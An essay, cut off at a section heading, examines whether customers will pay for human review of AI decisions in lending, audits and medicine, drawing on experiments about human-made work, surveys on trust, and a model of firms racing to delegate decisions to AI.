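# Reputation, certification and customer demand for human-reviewed AI decisions

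## What it means to sell human review of an AI decision

Lenders, insurers and employers use AI systems to decide things about people: who gets a loan, which claim to pay, whom to interview. In some of these firms a person checks what the system proposes, and in others nobody does. Human review means that a person examines an AI system's proposed decision and has the power to change it before it takes effect. It costs wages and time, so a firm may see it as an overhead to cut. A firm may also see it as something to sell. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, give the example of two American investment services. Wealthfront offers fully automated advice, and Vanguard Personal Advisor sets itself apart by adding access to human experts. (Access is not quite review. A client can have an expert to call and still receive advice that no person has checked.)

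If customers pay enough to make human review profitable, firms will keep it, and the market will slow the transfer of decisions to AI. Any restraint will have to come from outside the market when customers won't pay for review or can't tell what they are paying for.

### The delegation race

The delegation race is competition in which each firm hands more decisions to AI because its rivals do, even if all of them would prefer to keep more human control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect companies that maintain strict human oversight to fall behind those that cede control to AI, perhaps until they can no longer compete. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes this as a series of small decisions, each of which looks sensible because it saves time or money. Companies that build AI are already an example. According to Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues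 (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Anthropic's model Claude spends around 80% of the time in its working sessions idle, waiting for human input, and Anthropic's staff read about 50 transcripts a week out of roughly 100,000 that automated monitors flag. Once software does most of the steps, the remaining human steps set the pace of the whole process, so removing each one speeds it up more than removing the one before.

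Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model a similar race, though theirs concerns jobs rather than review. Each of *N* identical firms chooses what fraction of its tasks to automate. Automating a task saves the firm *s*, but it also puts someone out of work, and that person's lost spending reduces the whole sector's sales by *ℓ*. The firm keeps all of *s* but bears only its share of the loss, *ℓ/N*. It therefore automates up to the fraction (*s* − *ℓ/N*)/*k*, where *k* measures how quickly the remaining tasks get harder to automate. The fraction that maximizes the firms' combined profit is lower, (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. When both fractions lie between 0 and 1, the gap is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, which grows with the number of competitors and is zero for a monopolist. Automating to the higher level is each firm's best move whatever the others do, so foresight doesn't help and a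 voluntary agreement to hold back would not enforce itself.

Applying this result to human review would require identifying a loss that unreviewed decisions impose on the whole sector, such as falling trust in lenders, and a model of layoffs gives no estimate of that loss. The model also assumes that each task yields the same output whether a person or a machine does it, and that all firms sell at one price. This matters here because it leaves customers no way to prefer a firm that kept its workers.

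### The hope that customers will pay

If customers prefer decisions that a person has reviewed, a reviewed decision is a different product from an unreviewed one, and the seller can charge more for it. This extra amount is the review premium. If it covers the reviewer's wages, the firm will keep the reviewer out of self-interest, even if no law or agreement with rivals requires it.

Some economists expect demand for human involvement to grow as AI improves. Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, argues that as automation makes standard goods cheaper, people become richer and shift their spending towards things whose value depends on the human who provides them. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas defined this "relational sector" as the goods and services for which a human in the loop is part of the product's value. One of Imas's examples is Starbucks, which automated more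 of its coffee-making, decided that this was a mistake and went back to hiring more baristas per store. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* points out that the United States still has about 1.9 million waiters, even though restaurants have had tablets that take orders and payments for more than a decade. It also concedes that lower cost or higher quality can outweigh the human touch, as happened with the musicians who once accompanied silent films.

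*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, argues more broadly that AI may come to produce most culture, but people will dominate demand for it as long as they hold the money. People could then afford human involvement, but they might not want to pay for it. Demand for baristas and waiters is weak evidence that they would pay for human review, because customers meet baristas and waiters but borrowers don't meet the person who checks their loan file.

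*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports a two-wave survey in which 72% of respondents in the first wave and 67% in the second favored some combination of human and AI across the decisions they considered. The share fell mainly because fewer people favored AI decisions under human oversight. For loans, though, the average respondent wanted more human control in the second wave than in the first. Respondents did not have to pay for the option they preferred. Yang and colleagues observed behavior in a field experiment at a German savings bank, where customers followed investment advice more closely when a banker had the final say over it than when it came from AI alone. This does not show that customers would pay extra for the banker's involvement.

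### What "human in the loop" tells a customer

Sellers usually describe human review of AI decisions with the phrase "human in the loop", which means that a process includes human review but doesn't specify how thorough it is. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, quote a typical definition, "human input in the algorithmic decision-making process at some level", and judge it too vague to be of practical meaning. They say remotely operated machines have a real loop, because information travels from sensors to an operator and instructions travel back. A loan decision has no such return path. In an office, a colleague who is "in the loop" is just kept informed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list other origins of the phrase: aviation, where the human prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorizes the act; and machine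 learning, where the human supplies feedback for training.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a sharper test, based only on cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution, and on the loop if decisions go out by default but the person can stop or change them. A person whose sign-off is mandatory is therefore in the loop however routine the sign-off is, even if they are a clerk who approves a morning's worth of refusals without opening any of them. A lender could truthfully advertise that clerk's involvement, but it would be selling nominal review, which takes place on paper but has almost no chance of changing the decision. Baum and Laux themselves insist that, besides the right position, a person needs the capacity, information and authority to use it.

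Firms have legal reasons to involve a person in decisions, apart from customer demand. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and Wilson and colleagues worry that people lose its protection once a firm can point to some human involvement. Baum and Laux note that the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. This makes human involvement a less dependable way for lenders to avoid Article 22.

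### Three promises a seller can make

A seller who advertises human involvement may be promising that a person made the work, that a person reviewed the decision, or that a named person is accountable for it. Advertising can easily blur these promises, though any one of them can be true when the other two are false.

A human-made mark is a label stating that a person created a work and that AI did not generate it. A novel that someone wrote alone and published under a pen name could truthfully carry this mark, even though there was no AI decision to review and no named person answers for the book. A reader who found a historical error in it would have only the pseudonym to name in a complaint.

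When a bank refuses a loan, an AI system may have scored the application and drafted the refusal. A bank employee then reads the file and lets the result stand, despite having the power to overturn it. The employee has reviewed a decision made by the AI system, and the bank sends the letter in its own name without identifying the employee. The EU's new consumer credit directive gives borrowers a right to human intervention, but they have to ask for it, so the right doesn't guarantee that anyone looked at the file before the letter went out. According to the European Parliament's summary, the creditor must provide this intervention on request whenever automated processing plays a part in assessing creditworthiness. The directive's text, reproduced by the legal site Lawplayer, also includes a clear explanation of the assessment in that right. EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023) gives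 November 20, 2026 as the date of application.

An audit client is largely paying for the signature. Suppose software tests a company's ledgers and drafts the audit opinion, and a partner in the audit firm signs it without reading it. No person wrote or reviewed the opinion, but the partner is still responsible for it and can't use the failure to read it as a defense.

EU law on AI-written text draws similar lines. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) cover rules that have applied since August 2, 2026, including a duty to disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Under an exception, even an article written entirely by AI needs no label if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Because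 a company can hold that responsibility, the exception does not require a named individual to do so. The guidelines are stricter about the review itself. The law firm Reed Smith reads them as requiring a person with relevant knowledge and professional judgement to examine the substance deliberately, so a quick skim would not be enough.

The three promises also appeal to different motives. *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) distinguishes an instrumental reason to want humans in production, that they make the product better, from an intrinsic one, that buyers value human involvement for its own sake. A reader may care about a novelist for intrinsic reasons, but a borrower mostly wants the right answer, and someone who relies on an audit wants a person to hold responsible if the accounts turn out to be false. So even if people were shown to pay more for human-made novels,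 a bank could not infer much from that about what its borrowers will pay for review.

### The argument in five premises

The hope that human review can pay for itself, and hold back the delegation race in doing so, rests on five claims:

1. Enough customers will pay what the review costs.
2. They can tell a reviewed decision from an unreviewed one.
3. Something keeps sellers honest about whether they review.
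4. The review that customers buy is real.
5. The demand survives price competition and adds up to meaningful restraint.

Surveys and experiments most directly test the claim that customers would pay for human review, but even a clear yes would leave most of the argument unsupported. A borrower who would gladly pay for review has no reason to pay a lender who may keep the fee without doing the review. A loan decision is close to what economists call a credence good, one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it, because a reviewed refusal reads just like an unreviewed one. Honest sellers can overcome some of this problem if a reputation, a certification mark or a professional license makes their claim trustworthy, since the borrower then doesn't need to see the review happen.

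A company can also be honest about selling human review without providing real review. In the example of the clerk with the morning's refusals, the lender does what it promised, but its customers get almost nothing for their money.

The last premise requires more than a profitable niche. One lender could do well for decades selling reviewed decisions to people who care about them while every other lender automates fully, and the race to automate would hardly slow. Review may also benefit people other than the buyer, and the buyer has little reason to pay for that benefit.

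### An invented lender

In this hypothetical example with invented figures, a lender uses an AI system to decide loan applications and could add a five-minute human review to each decision. A wrong decision might be refusing a creditworthy borrower, who then takes a more expensive loan elsewhere.

| Item | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| Cost of an AI decision | 10 cents |
| Cost of a five-minute human review | $5 |
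| Cost to the customer of a wrong decision | $1,000 |
| Wrong decisions without review | 0.8% |
| Wrong decisions with review | 0.2% |
| Value to the customer of the errors that review prevents | $6 per decision |
| Most that one customer in five would pay for review | $8 |
| Most that each remaining customer would pay | $1 |

Human review lowers a customer's chance of losing $1,000 by 0.6 percentage points, which saves the customer $6 on average. One in five customers understand this and also value human involvement itself at $2, so review is worth $8 to them. The rest would gain the same $6, but they underestimate the risk of a wrong decision and would pay only $1 to reduce it.

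## Whether customers pay more for human-made work

Of the $8 that the invented lender's keenest customers would pay for review, $2 is for human involvement itself. Whether real buyers would pay for human involvement is easiest to test with creative work, because a researcher can give two groups the same story or picture and change only who they believe made it. If buyers show no preference for human involvement there, they are unlikely to show one for loan review.

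### Lower marks for the same work

Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. Participants read a poem or a short piece of prose, which the researchers attributed to an AI model for some and to a person for others. Readers who believed an AI model had written the piece rated it 6.2% lower on average, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a summary from Berg's business school, Michigan Ross.

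The three researchers call this gap the AI disclosure penalty. They tried to shrink it by giving the AI a name and a face, having people first read an article about AI's emotional abilities, and switching stories between the first and third person, but nothing worked reliably. In one experiment the texts were prize-winning stories by human writers, and readers who thought AI had written them still marked them down, so clumsy AI prose can't explain the penalty. Readers marked the stories down just as far when they thought a person had written them with an AI model's help. The penalty seems to come from perceived authenticity, because readers found supposed AI work less authentic, and the penalty disappeared once the researchers controlled for this. The last of these experiments ran in June 2024, so the penalty may have changed as AI text became ordinary.

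The pattern is similar for pictures. In one exercise from experiments by Horton, White and Iyengar, which Columbia Business School summarizes, participants valued art labeled as AI-made 62% lower than art labeled as human-made. They valued joint work by a human and an AI somewhere in between, which is better than Raj and colleagues' results for writing would suggest. The 62% is a difference between participants' estimates of what a painting was worth, and they did not have to buy it.

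It also matters whether people favor human work or dislike AI work, because a seller of human work can charge extra only if they favor it. In research described by MIT Sloan, Yunhao Zhang found that people favored content they knew a human had made and had no aversion to AI content as such. That is encouraging for anyone hoping to sell human work, but like the ratings, it shows what people like without showing what they will pay.

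### Handmade goods and rising incomes

Some handwork survived earlier competition from cheaper machine-made goods. In 1899 the economist Thorstein Veblen compared a hand-wrought silver spoon with a machine-made copy in base metal. Open Forum's *Of art and artifice* recounts that Veblen thought people would value the handmade spoon more once they knew which one it was, even if the two looked identical, and that he saw much of this buying as a display of wealth.

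Adam Ozimek of the Economic Innovation Group offers more recent cases. Hotels and bars still hire pianists, although the player piano dates from 1895. Craft fairs remain popular even though Amazon sells much the same things, nearly always for less. In 2008 a supposed Picasso that had sold for $2 million turned out to be a forgery, and its owner was unhappy even though it looked exactly like a real one.

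These cases are weaker evidence than they seem because they include only the survivors. A premium for handwork can last for a century while most of the trade disappears. A busy craft fair doesn't show how many cabinetmakers went out of business, and Ozimek concedes that factories now make the vast majority of furniture. He also points out that the United States has more than 200,000 working musicians and composers, the most since at least 1850. But a reader commented on the essay that the population has grown more than four and a half times since 1900 while the number of musicians has grown only two and a half times, which leaves about half as many musicians per person.

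Imas forecasts that richer people will spend more on human work. The forecast starts from an estimate by the economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes explain more than 75% of past shifts in spending from farming to manufacturing and then to services. Falling prices explain the rest. American households in the top fifth by income spend about 4.3 times as much overall as those in the bottom fifth, but the ratio is much larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education.

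Imas suggests that this kind of spending might not run out, since people want things partly because others can't have them, and a desire that depends on comparison with other people is hard to satisfy permanently. In experiments by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, willingness to pay roughly doubled when participants learned that a random subset of people would be unable to get the same product.

The economist Philip Trammell objected in the comments that rich people have spent more than poor people on human performers since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer, yet performers' share of total spending is still close to zero. He thinks this is because technology keeps producing new things to buy, which advanced AI would speed up. His objection is a serious problem for forecasts about the whole economy, but it doesn't settle whether a buyer today would pay more for a human-made work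 than for a similar AI-made one.

### A story with two possible authors

Researchers can't find out what something is worth to people just by asking, because people don't have to pay the price they name. A common solution is the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, in which the buyer names a maximum price and a random draw then sets the actual price. If the drawn price is at or below the maximum, the buyer pays it and gets the good. Otherwise the buyer pays nothing and doesn't get the good. The buyer does best by naming what the good is actually worth to them. Suppose the end of a story is worth 20 cents to a reader. If the reader names 30 cents, they might have to pay 25, and if they name 10, they might miss a chance to buy it for 15.

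Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, used this method on 654 Americans. The researchers gave everyone a short biography of Jason Brown, a real and acclaimed author, and said they would read an unpublished story representative of his work. GPT-4 had written the story, which imitated Brown's style and was about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. The researchers told half the participants that ChatGPT wrote it and let the other half assume Brown did. They stopped the story as the professor began to answer a student's email, then asked how much of a 50-cent bonus each reader would give up to see the ending, and how many minutes of transcription work, up to six, they would do for it.

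The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, with the largest drops for authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. Willingness to pay differed by 0.2 cents, or 1.1%, and willingness to work differed by 0.04 minutes. Readers who saw the AI label spent about as long on the story as the others.

Afterwards, 36.6% of participants said they would pay more for human writing. Most of them said human work was more meaningful, and 63.9% said they cared about writers' livelihoods. Their ratings were consistent with this, since those who saw the AI label rated the story half a standard deviation lower than those who didn't. But even among them, the amount offered was nearly the same under both labels.

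The gap between what people say and what they pay may be a little smaller than this suggests. In the same data, readers were willing to pay 4.8 cents more for each standard deviation increase in their rating. If a label-driven drop in ratings reduced payment at that rate, the AI label should have lowered the average price of around 18 cents by about 1.3 cents. The reported figures imply a margin of error of roughly 2 cents either way, so the experiment was too small to distinguish a 1.3-cent penalty from none. But it does make a large premium very unlikely, including one near the 62% that people reported for paintings they didn't have to buy.

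One of the 16 experiments by Raj and colleagues supports the same conclusion. It let 864 readers give up a 10-cent bonus for another piece by the same kind of author, and the AI label made no significant difference to how many did. *Artificial Aesthetics* (Karim, 2026) found that people don't necessarily pay more for what they like, even when no human author is involved. The 117 participants in that experiment bid for access to four anonymous AI models. They had consistent preferences about the models' style, but their style ratings had no significant relationship with their bids.

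### Games with and without a human designer

Abel and Johnson held the work constant, which is a good way to measure the effect of a label but leaves out competition between human and AI work. Conlon and Schwardmann built a small market with both. In their Study 1, 296 people each designed three computer games by instructing an AI coding agent. They began with a plain black-and-white game, such as falling blocks, and had three rounds to change it, testing it between rounds. For the competing AI games, a language model wrote one redesign idea and passed it to the same coding agent, with no chance to test or improve the result.

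Acting as customers, the participants then tried a new game and the plain one it was based on. They stated the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play the new game instead of the plain one for at least a minute. The payment rule was again the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method. On average, they would pay 47 cents for an AI-designed game and 37 cents for a human-designed one.

That 10-cent gap reflects both how good the games are and how buyers feel about who designed them. To separate the two, Conlon and Schwardmann told a random half of the customers who had designed each game and told the other half nothing. Only the customers who were told could respond to a game's origin as well as to the game itself. If people value human involvement for its own sake, the AI games' lead should be smaller among those customers, and the difference between the two groups' leads measures that preference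 in cents.

Study 3 repeated the test with 549 new customers who had never designed a game, and added games by 180 professionals, including game developers and graphic designers.

| Customers | AI lead without labels | AI lead with labels | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 11.8 cents | 7.5 cents | 4.3 cents (p = 0.33) |
| Studies 1 and 3 together | 6.8 cents | 6.0 cents | 0.8 cents (p = 0.79) |

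The labels made no statistically significant difference. Without them, customers couldn't tell which games were human-designed, giving AI games a 59.3% chance and human games a 58.2% chance. With labels, customers correctly remembered the designer for 92.8% of games, so they had noticed the information.

Some readers told Abel and Johnson that they cared about writers' livelihoods. Study 3 is directly relevant to that concern because it varied what customers were told about the human designer's pay. Customers behaved alike whether they learned that the designer would receive the price they named or that the price would not affect the designer's pay.

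The margin of error is wide, so these results don't firmly rule out a preference for human work. The pooled figures are compatible with a human premium of 6 or 7 cents, nearly a fifth of what customers paid for a human-designed game, and Study 1 alone is compatible with a larger one. But the 4.3 cents in Study 1 didn't come from customers paying more for human games. They paid about 3 cents less for human games with a label than for those without one, which could easily be chance, and the drop for AI games was larger. When customers knew exactly what they were buying, they still paid significantly more for the AI games.

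### How far the results reach

Both experiments involved very small sums, though Conlon and Schwardmann reply that 37 cents for about a minute of play is twice the price per minute of an American movie ticket. Small stakes could distort the answer in either direction. Favoring a human costs very little when the whole purchase is worth 37 cents, so even buyers who care only slightly about the principle could act on it. But people may not think about their principles when buying a minute of a falling-block game, and might do so before spending $30 on a hardback.

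The human label in the game experiment was also weak, because it described a game as "designed by another participant who worked with an AI, just like you did". Readers in Raj and colleagues' study penalized human work with AI help as heavily as work by AI alone. If game buyers feel the same way, they had no reason to pay more for either kind of game. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of what a human-made mark would be worth on a game that a person coded by hand. It provides better evidence about products that AI builds under human direction, which are closer to what a firm advertising a human in the loop offers.

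The designers were also anonymous, and Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that familiarity between a producer and a customer might bring out a preference that a label alone doesn't. Abel and Johnson used a named author with a biography and a reputation, and found no premium. But their readers had first seen Brown's name only minutes earlier, and were asked to pay halfway through a story, when they wanted to know how it ended. Someone deciding whether to start a book labeled as AI-written might behave differently.

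Finally, participants chose in private, and none of them took home anything rare. Abel and Johnson note that people may pay more for human writing when others can see them do it. Veblen's spoon likewise works as display only if other people see it, and nobody watches a minute of play on an online research platform.

### Luxury goods and fans

The evidence that customers pay more for human-made work looks strongest when the work is scarce. Imas and Graelin Mandel had people bid on physical art prints, and varied both the part AI had played in making them and the number of copies. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print and 21% to the value of an AI-made one. Imas thinks this is because buyers assume anything made with AI could always be made again.

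So a premium for human work is most likely where copies are few and the buyer cares about owning one. Even there, work without a human maker can sell for a high price. Columbia Business School notes that a portrait of Alan Turing by a robot called Ai-Da sold at auction for $1.08 million in November 2024. The buyer was presumably paying for the novelty and the story behind it. A hundredth robot portrait might sell for much less, whereas collectors have been buying human painters' work for centuries.

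Fans differ from other customers because they want the work of a particular person. Someone who has read every book by a novelist would feel cheated to learn that AI had written the latest, however good it was, and the publisher can charge for that loyalty. An unknown writer has no such loyalty, even with a human-made mark on the cover. Conlon and Schwardmann expect their results to apply to the creative work that sustains many mid-level jobs, but are less sure about superstar markets such as music and books. No human stars emerged in their own market. Hundreds of different people designed the human games, yet the best of those games did no better than the best AI games.

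Buyers also respond to who they think made a work, and they can be wrong. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) analyzes a test in which 11,123 people guessed whether humans or AI had made each of 50 pictures. People's favorites tended to be pictures they believed were human-made, but AI made the two pictures most often named as favorites. An AI work that passes for human-made can therefore earn any premium for human work, unless something like a certification mark lets buyers tell them apart.

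A bank's loan review has almost none of the features that might support a premium in art. The bank can review any number of files, borrowers don't show off reviewed loans to their friends, and the reviewer has no following. The $2 that the invented lender's customers pay for human involvement itself is therefore the most doubtful figure in the example. Without it, those customers would still pay $6 to avoid the errors that review prevents, which is $1 more than the $5 cost, but the lender would have to sell review on its accuracy.

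## Whether customers want a human in advice and consequential decisions

Borrowers may want a person involved in a loan decision even if they don't care which person it is. They may expect a person to prevent errors, want someone to appeal to or to blame if the decision turns out badly, or just find human involvement comforting. Many surveys measure only whether people prefer a human, without separating these reasons. Better AI doesn't weaken all of them equally.

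### What better AI does to each reason

Better AI most directly weakens the hope of fewer errors. A reviewer helps by catching the AI's mistakes and does harm by overturning decisions that were correct. Suppose the AI gets a share *e* of decisions wrong, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of those errors but wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct decisions. Review then lowers the error rate by

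*ec* − (1 − *e*)*f*

The invented lender's review cuts wrong decisions from 0.8% to 0.2%, as it would if the reviewer caught three-quarters of the errors and never overturned a correct decision. If the AI got only 0.6% of decisions wrong, the same reviewer would save the customer $4.50 instead of $6, less than the $5 the review costs. If the reviewer also overturned one correct decision in 500, the saving would fall to about $2.50. Once the AI's error rate dropped below roughly 0.27%, this reviewer would cause more errors than they prevented.

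British breast screening may already be close to this point. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* models what happens to 100,000 women whose scans are read by two people, by one person and AI, by two people and AI, or by AI alone. Two people with AI produced the largest health benefit, but the improvement was too small to justify its cost. AI alone was the most cost-effective and would save the National Health Service about £26 million a year. The differences in accuracy behind these results are small and may shrink in ordinary clinics.

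Demand for appeals should also weaken as errors become rarer, if people want appeals only to correct errors. But people who think they deserve a hearing will want one however accurate the system is. Even a very accurate system sometimes makes mistakes, and the person affected may still want somebody to answer for them. A preference for humans based on comfort depends least on error rates, so it could persist even if humans lose any advantage in accuracy, though it could also fade as people get used to AI.

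### Advice at a German savings bank

The savings-bank experiment by Yang and colleagues provides the strongest evidence on comfort. The bank was considering letting customers invest in personal loans, and the researchers trained an AI model on about a million past loans to predict which borrowers would default. The model was right for 73% of the loans they held back to test it.

In September 2021, 27 of the bank's advisers each judged ten loans, saw the AI's estimate of the risk, and then made a final recommendation. Their final recommendations differed from the AI's 30% of the time. They were three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

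That autumn, research assistants recruited 137 customers at two branches. The researchers later dropped seven who had given the same answer for every loan, leaving 130. For each of ten loans, customers had €100 of the researchers' money to invest or keep, and decided once before and once after seeing advice. A lottery paid at least one in ten customers the real result of one of their decisions.

The researchers told 45 customers that the advice came from AI, and 42 that it came from a banker who had worked with AI. The other 43 received the same advice from the banker and AI, but were told only about the banker.

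The AI's advice and the banker-and-AI advice were identical for four of the ten loans, so those loans offer the cleanest comparison. Customers' final choices followed the advice 79.2% of the time when they thought it came from a banker working with AI and 68.3% when they thought it came from AI alone. Across all ten loans, the gap was 15.5 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for differences in the advice and in customers' initial choices. The advice was right for seven of the ten loans, so following it was usually wise. Yang and colleagues estimate that customers who heard that a banker had worked with AI earned about 45% more than those who heard only about AI.

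Yang and colleagues conclude that the banker is mainly an emotional cue that reassures customers when they are unsure what to do. A "human" label worked about as well as a "human with AI" label. If customers had followed the banker because they expected a banker and an AI system to catch each other's mistakes and give better advice, they should have trusted the pair more than a banker alone. Most of the effect also came from riskier loans, where the banker's involvement raised agreement with the advice by 21 percentage points. For less risky loans, the increase was 9 points, which was not statistically significant.

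The branch experiment couldn't establish this by itself, partly because the descriptions of the advisers differed. Customers who heard about AI were also told how accurate it was, while those who heard only about a banker were told that he or she had money at stake. The researchers therefore ran an online experiment in 2024 with 100 German speakers, 87 of whom were included in the analysis. Everyone saw the same advice and was told that it was right about 70% of the time. Participants followed it 71% of the time when a banker was involved and 65% when one wasn't. That gap was not statistically significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.08), but it was a significant 7 percentage points in the researchers' main analysis, which adjusted for other differences.

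Before learning who would advise them, participants guessed that AI would be right about 70% of the time and that a banker alone would be right less often. So a belief that bankers are more accurate can't easily explain why people followed them. The researchers also asked whether participants felt that the adviser shared responsibility for the decision, which comes close to asking whether they wanted someone to blame, but the banker made no significant difference to the answers. The banker did increase what the researchers call emotional trust, but only among participants who had been unsure of their own choices. This finding is fragile because it comes from 87 people and emotional trust was one of five possible explanations that the researchers tested.

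If the emotional explanation is right, the label can attract customers even if the review doesn't improve the advice. The bankers in the experiment did not measurably improve the accuracy of the advice, but customers still followed it more closely. A bank could probably get much the same response by advertising a banker who never changes anything, which would cost far less than a careful review. Yang and colleagues warn that the label might also make customers follow bad advice.

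The advice was free, and customers were investing money that the researchers had given them, so the experiment doesn't show whether customers would pay more for human review. Yang and colleagues suggest that people may become willing to pay more over time if human involvement leads them to better decisions, but they didn't test this. They also expect signs of human involvement to matter less as AI becomes more accurate. If so, even the comfort customers take from human involvement is partly a response to doubts about the AI.

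### Choosing with the price in view

People may like having a person involved and still choose an algorithm when it is cheaper. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?* describes a survey, from January 2025 or earlier, in which the law professors Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch gave each of about 4,000 people one of four hypothetical decisions: who would win a coffee-shop gift card, who would get a bank loan, who would enter a promising clinical trial, or whether the respondent would have to pay a traffic fine. They assigned a human or an algorithm to decide, gave details such as the cost, speed and error rate of each, and let respondents switch.

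Overall, 52.2% of people chose the algorithm. This doesn't measure a pure taste for algorithms, because the survey sometimes made the algorithm cheaper, faster or more accurate. How much those details moved people is more useful:

| What the survey told people | What they chose |
|---|---|
| The algorithm has a better price | 61% chose the algorithm |
| Both have the same price | 43% chose the algorithm |
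| The algorithm is faster | 57% chose the algorithm |
| Both are equally fast | 48% chose the algorithm |
| One makes many errors and the other few | 74% chose the more accurate one |
| Nothing about accuracy | 65% chose the human |

When respondents were told that the human and the AI were equally accurate, they split about evenly. So the 65% who chose a human without any accuracy information seem to have guessed that the human would make fewer mistakes. Lenders rarely tell borrowers their error rates, so this guess may support demand for human review at first. But that demand would fall if a lender could show that its AI system was just as accurate without a reviewer.

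Price affected people's choice between an algorithm and a human more than accuracy or speed did. When the prices were equal, only 26% of people chose an algorithm with a high error rate over a human whose accuracy was unknown. This rose to 42% when the algorithm was meaningfully cheaper.

People wanted a human more often as the stakes rose, and 56% chose one for the traffic fine, though 58.4% chose the algorithm for the bank loan, about the same share as for the gift card. That is discouraging for the invented lender, whose five-minute review costs 50 times as much as the AI decision. But all these choices were hypothetical, and people's experience of AI has changed a lot since the survey.

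*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before, most of whom viewed it positively. Each person considered nine tasks, each from a different area of life, such as travel, health or personal finance. On a scale from 1 to 5, they trusted an AI agent less (3.02) than a human worker (3.41) or a human working with AI (3.43). They trusted AI alone least for mental health and emotional support (2.49), and in 32% of those cases they wanted AI to do none of the task. For personal finance, 19% wanted AI to do none of the task and 17% wanted it to do all of it.

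Many people who wanted a human to keep control meant themselves. One participant wanted AI to find times for an appointment but to ask for approval before booking it. A firm can offer this kind of control with a confirmation button, so it has no reviewer's wages to cover. Wheeler and colleagues also asked what people would pay for an automated version of each task. The median answer was $10 for a single use, but this doesn't measure how much extra people would pay for human review. People who expected automation to save them money also wanted more automation.

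### Patients and their doctors

A preference for a human ought to be strongest in medicine, because mistakes can be serious and patients are often frightened. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* describes an older experiment by Longoni and colleagues in which 40% of people signed up for a free stress diagnosis when a human would provide it, and 26% when a computer would. The researchers told both groups that the diagnosis was equally accurate, so a difference in stated accuracy can't explain the gap. Since the diagnosis was free, the experiment doesn't show how many people would have paid extra for the human.

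Patients are less consistent about doctors who use AI. The same article reports an experiment by Chen and Cui in which 1,762 American adults trusted a doctor less, and were less inclined to seek care, when they read that the doctor used AI. But *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* compares nine studies and finds that most cancer patients preferred a doctor who uses AI to a doctor alone or AI alone. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* similarly found that 62% of hospital patients felt positive about facilities that use AI to help with diagnosis. The useful comparison for a hospital deciding whether to remove the doctor is between AI with a doctor and AI alone.

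Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, compared how a clinician's presence and the AI's performance affected the choices of 3,000 American adults in the winter of 2024–25. Respondents imagined having a rash that AI would diagnose from a photograph, and repeatedly chose between two visits whose features the researchers had varied at random. A clinician's presence made people 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit. Compared with AI that was worse than a general practitioner, AI as good as a general practitioner added 19.1 points, and AI better than a specialist added 32.5.

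If these effects can be added together, the average respondent would slightly prefer a clinician with AI that matches a general practitioner (37.5 points) to AI alone that beats a specialist (32.5 points). That suggests people would give up some accuracy to have a clinician there. But the averages can't show whether the clinician matters less when the AI is better, and all the visits cost the same, so respondents never had to pay more for a clinician.

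Some other choice experiments do include prices. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, review 27 studies, eight of which estimated what people would pay for particular features. Two of these put a price on human involvement:

- In an Australian study of radiation therapy, 533 members of the public would pay about US$79 more for AI that assists staff than for AI that works autonomously. The review groups this figure with monthly and per-visit prices.
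- In a Chinese study, 203 tuberculosis patients would pay 23 yuan, or about US$3.25, more for a service from AI and a physician than for one from AI alone.

These are the closest figures to a review premium in the medical evidence, and they are far apart. The Australian figure would more than cover the cost of the invented lender's five-minute review. The Chinese figure would not, although wages are also lower in China. Both figures come from hypothetical choices, and the creative-work experiments showed that a stated premium can disappear when people spend real money. A mistake could also harm a radiation patient much more than it would harm most borrowers.

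Effectiveness mattered most to patients, clinicians and the public in 17 of the 30 settings that the reviewed studies covered. Responsibility ranked first in two, from Denmark and Singapore, which suggests that some people want somebody to answer for a medical decision. In a separate Australian study, 82 radiation-therapy professionals would accept a 111-minute wait to keep accuracy from falling below its current level, but only a 32-minute wait to have AI assist staff instead of working autonomously.

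Comfort may not always require a person either. In a South Korean study in the same review, people would pay US$2.31 more a month for a mental-health chatbot with facial expressions and empathetic responses than for one with no expression. Customers might therefore accept some reassurance from a machine, which would weaken the case for paying a person to provide it.

### Job applicants and the right to appeal

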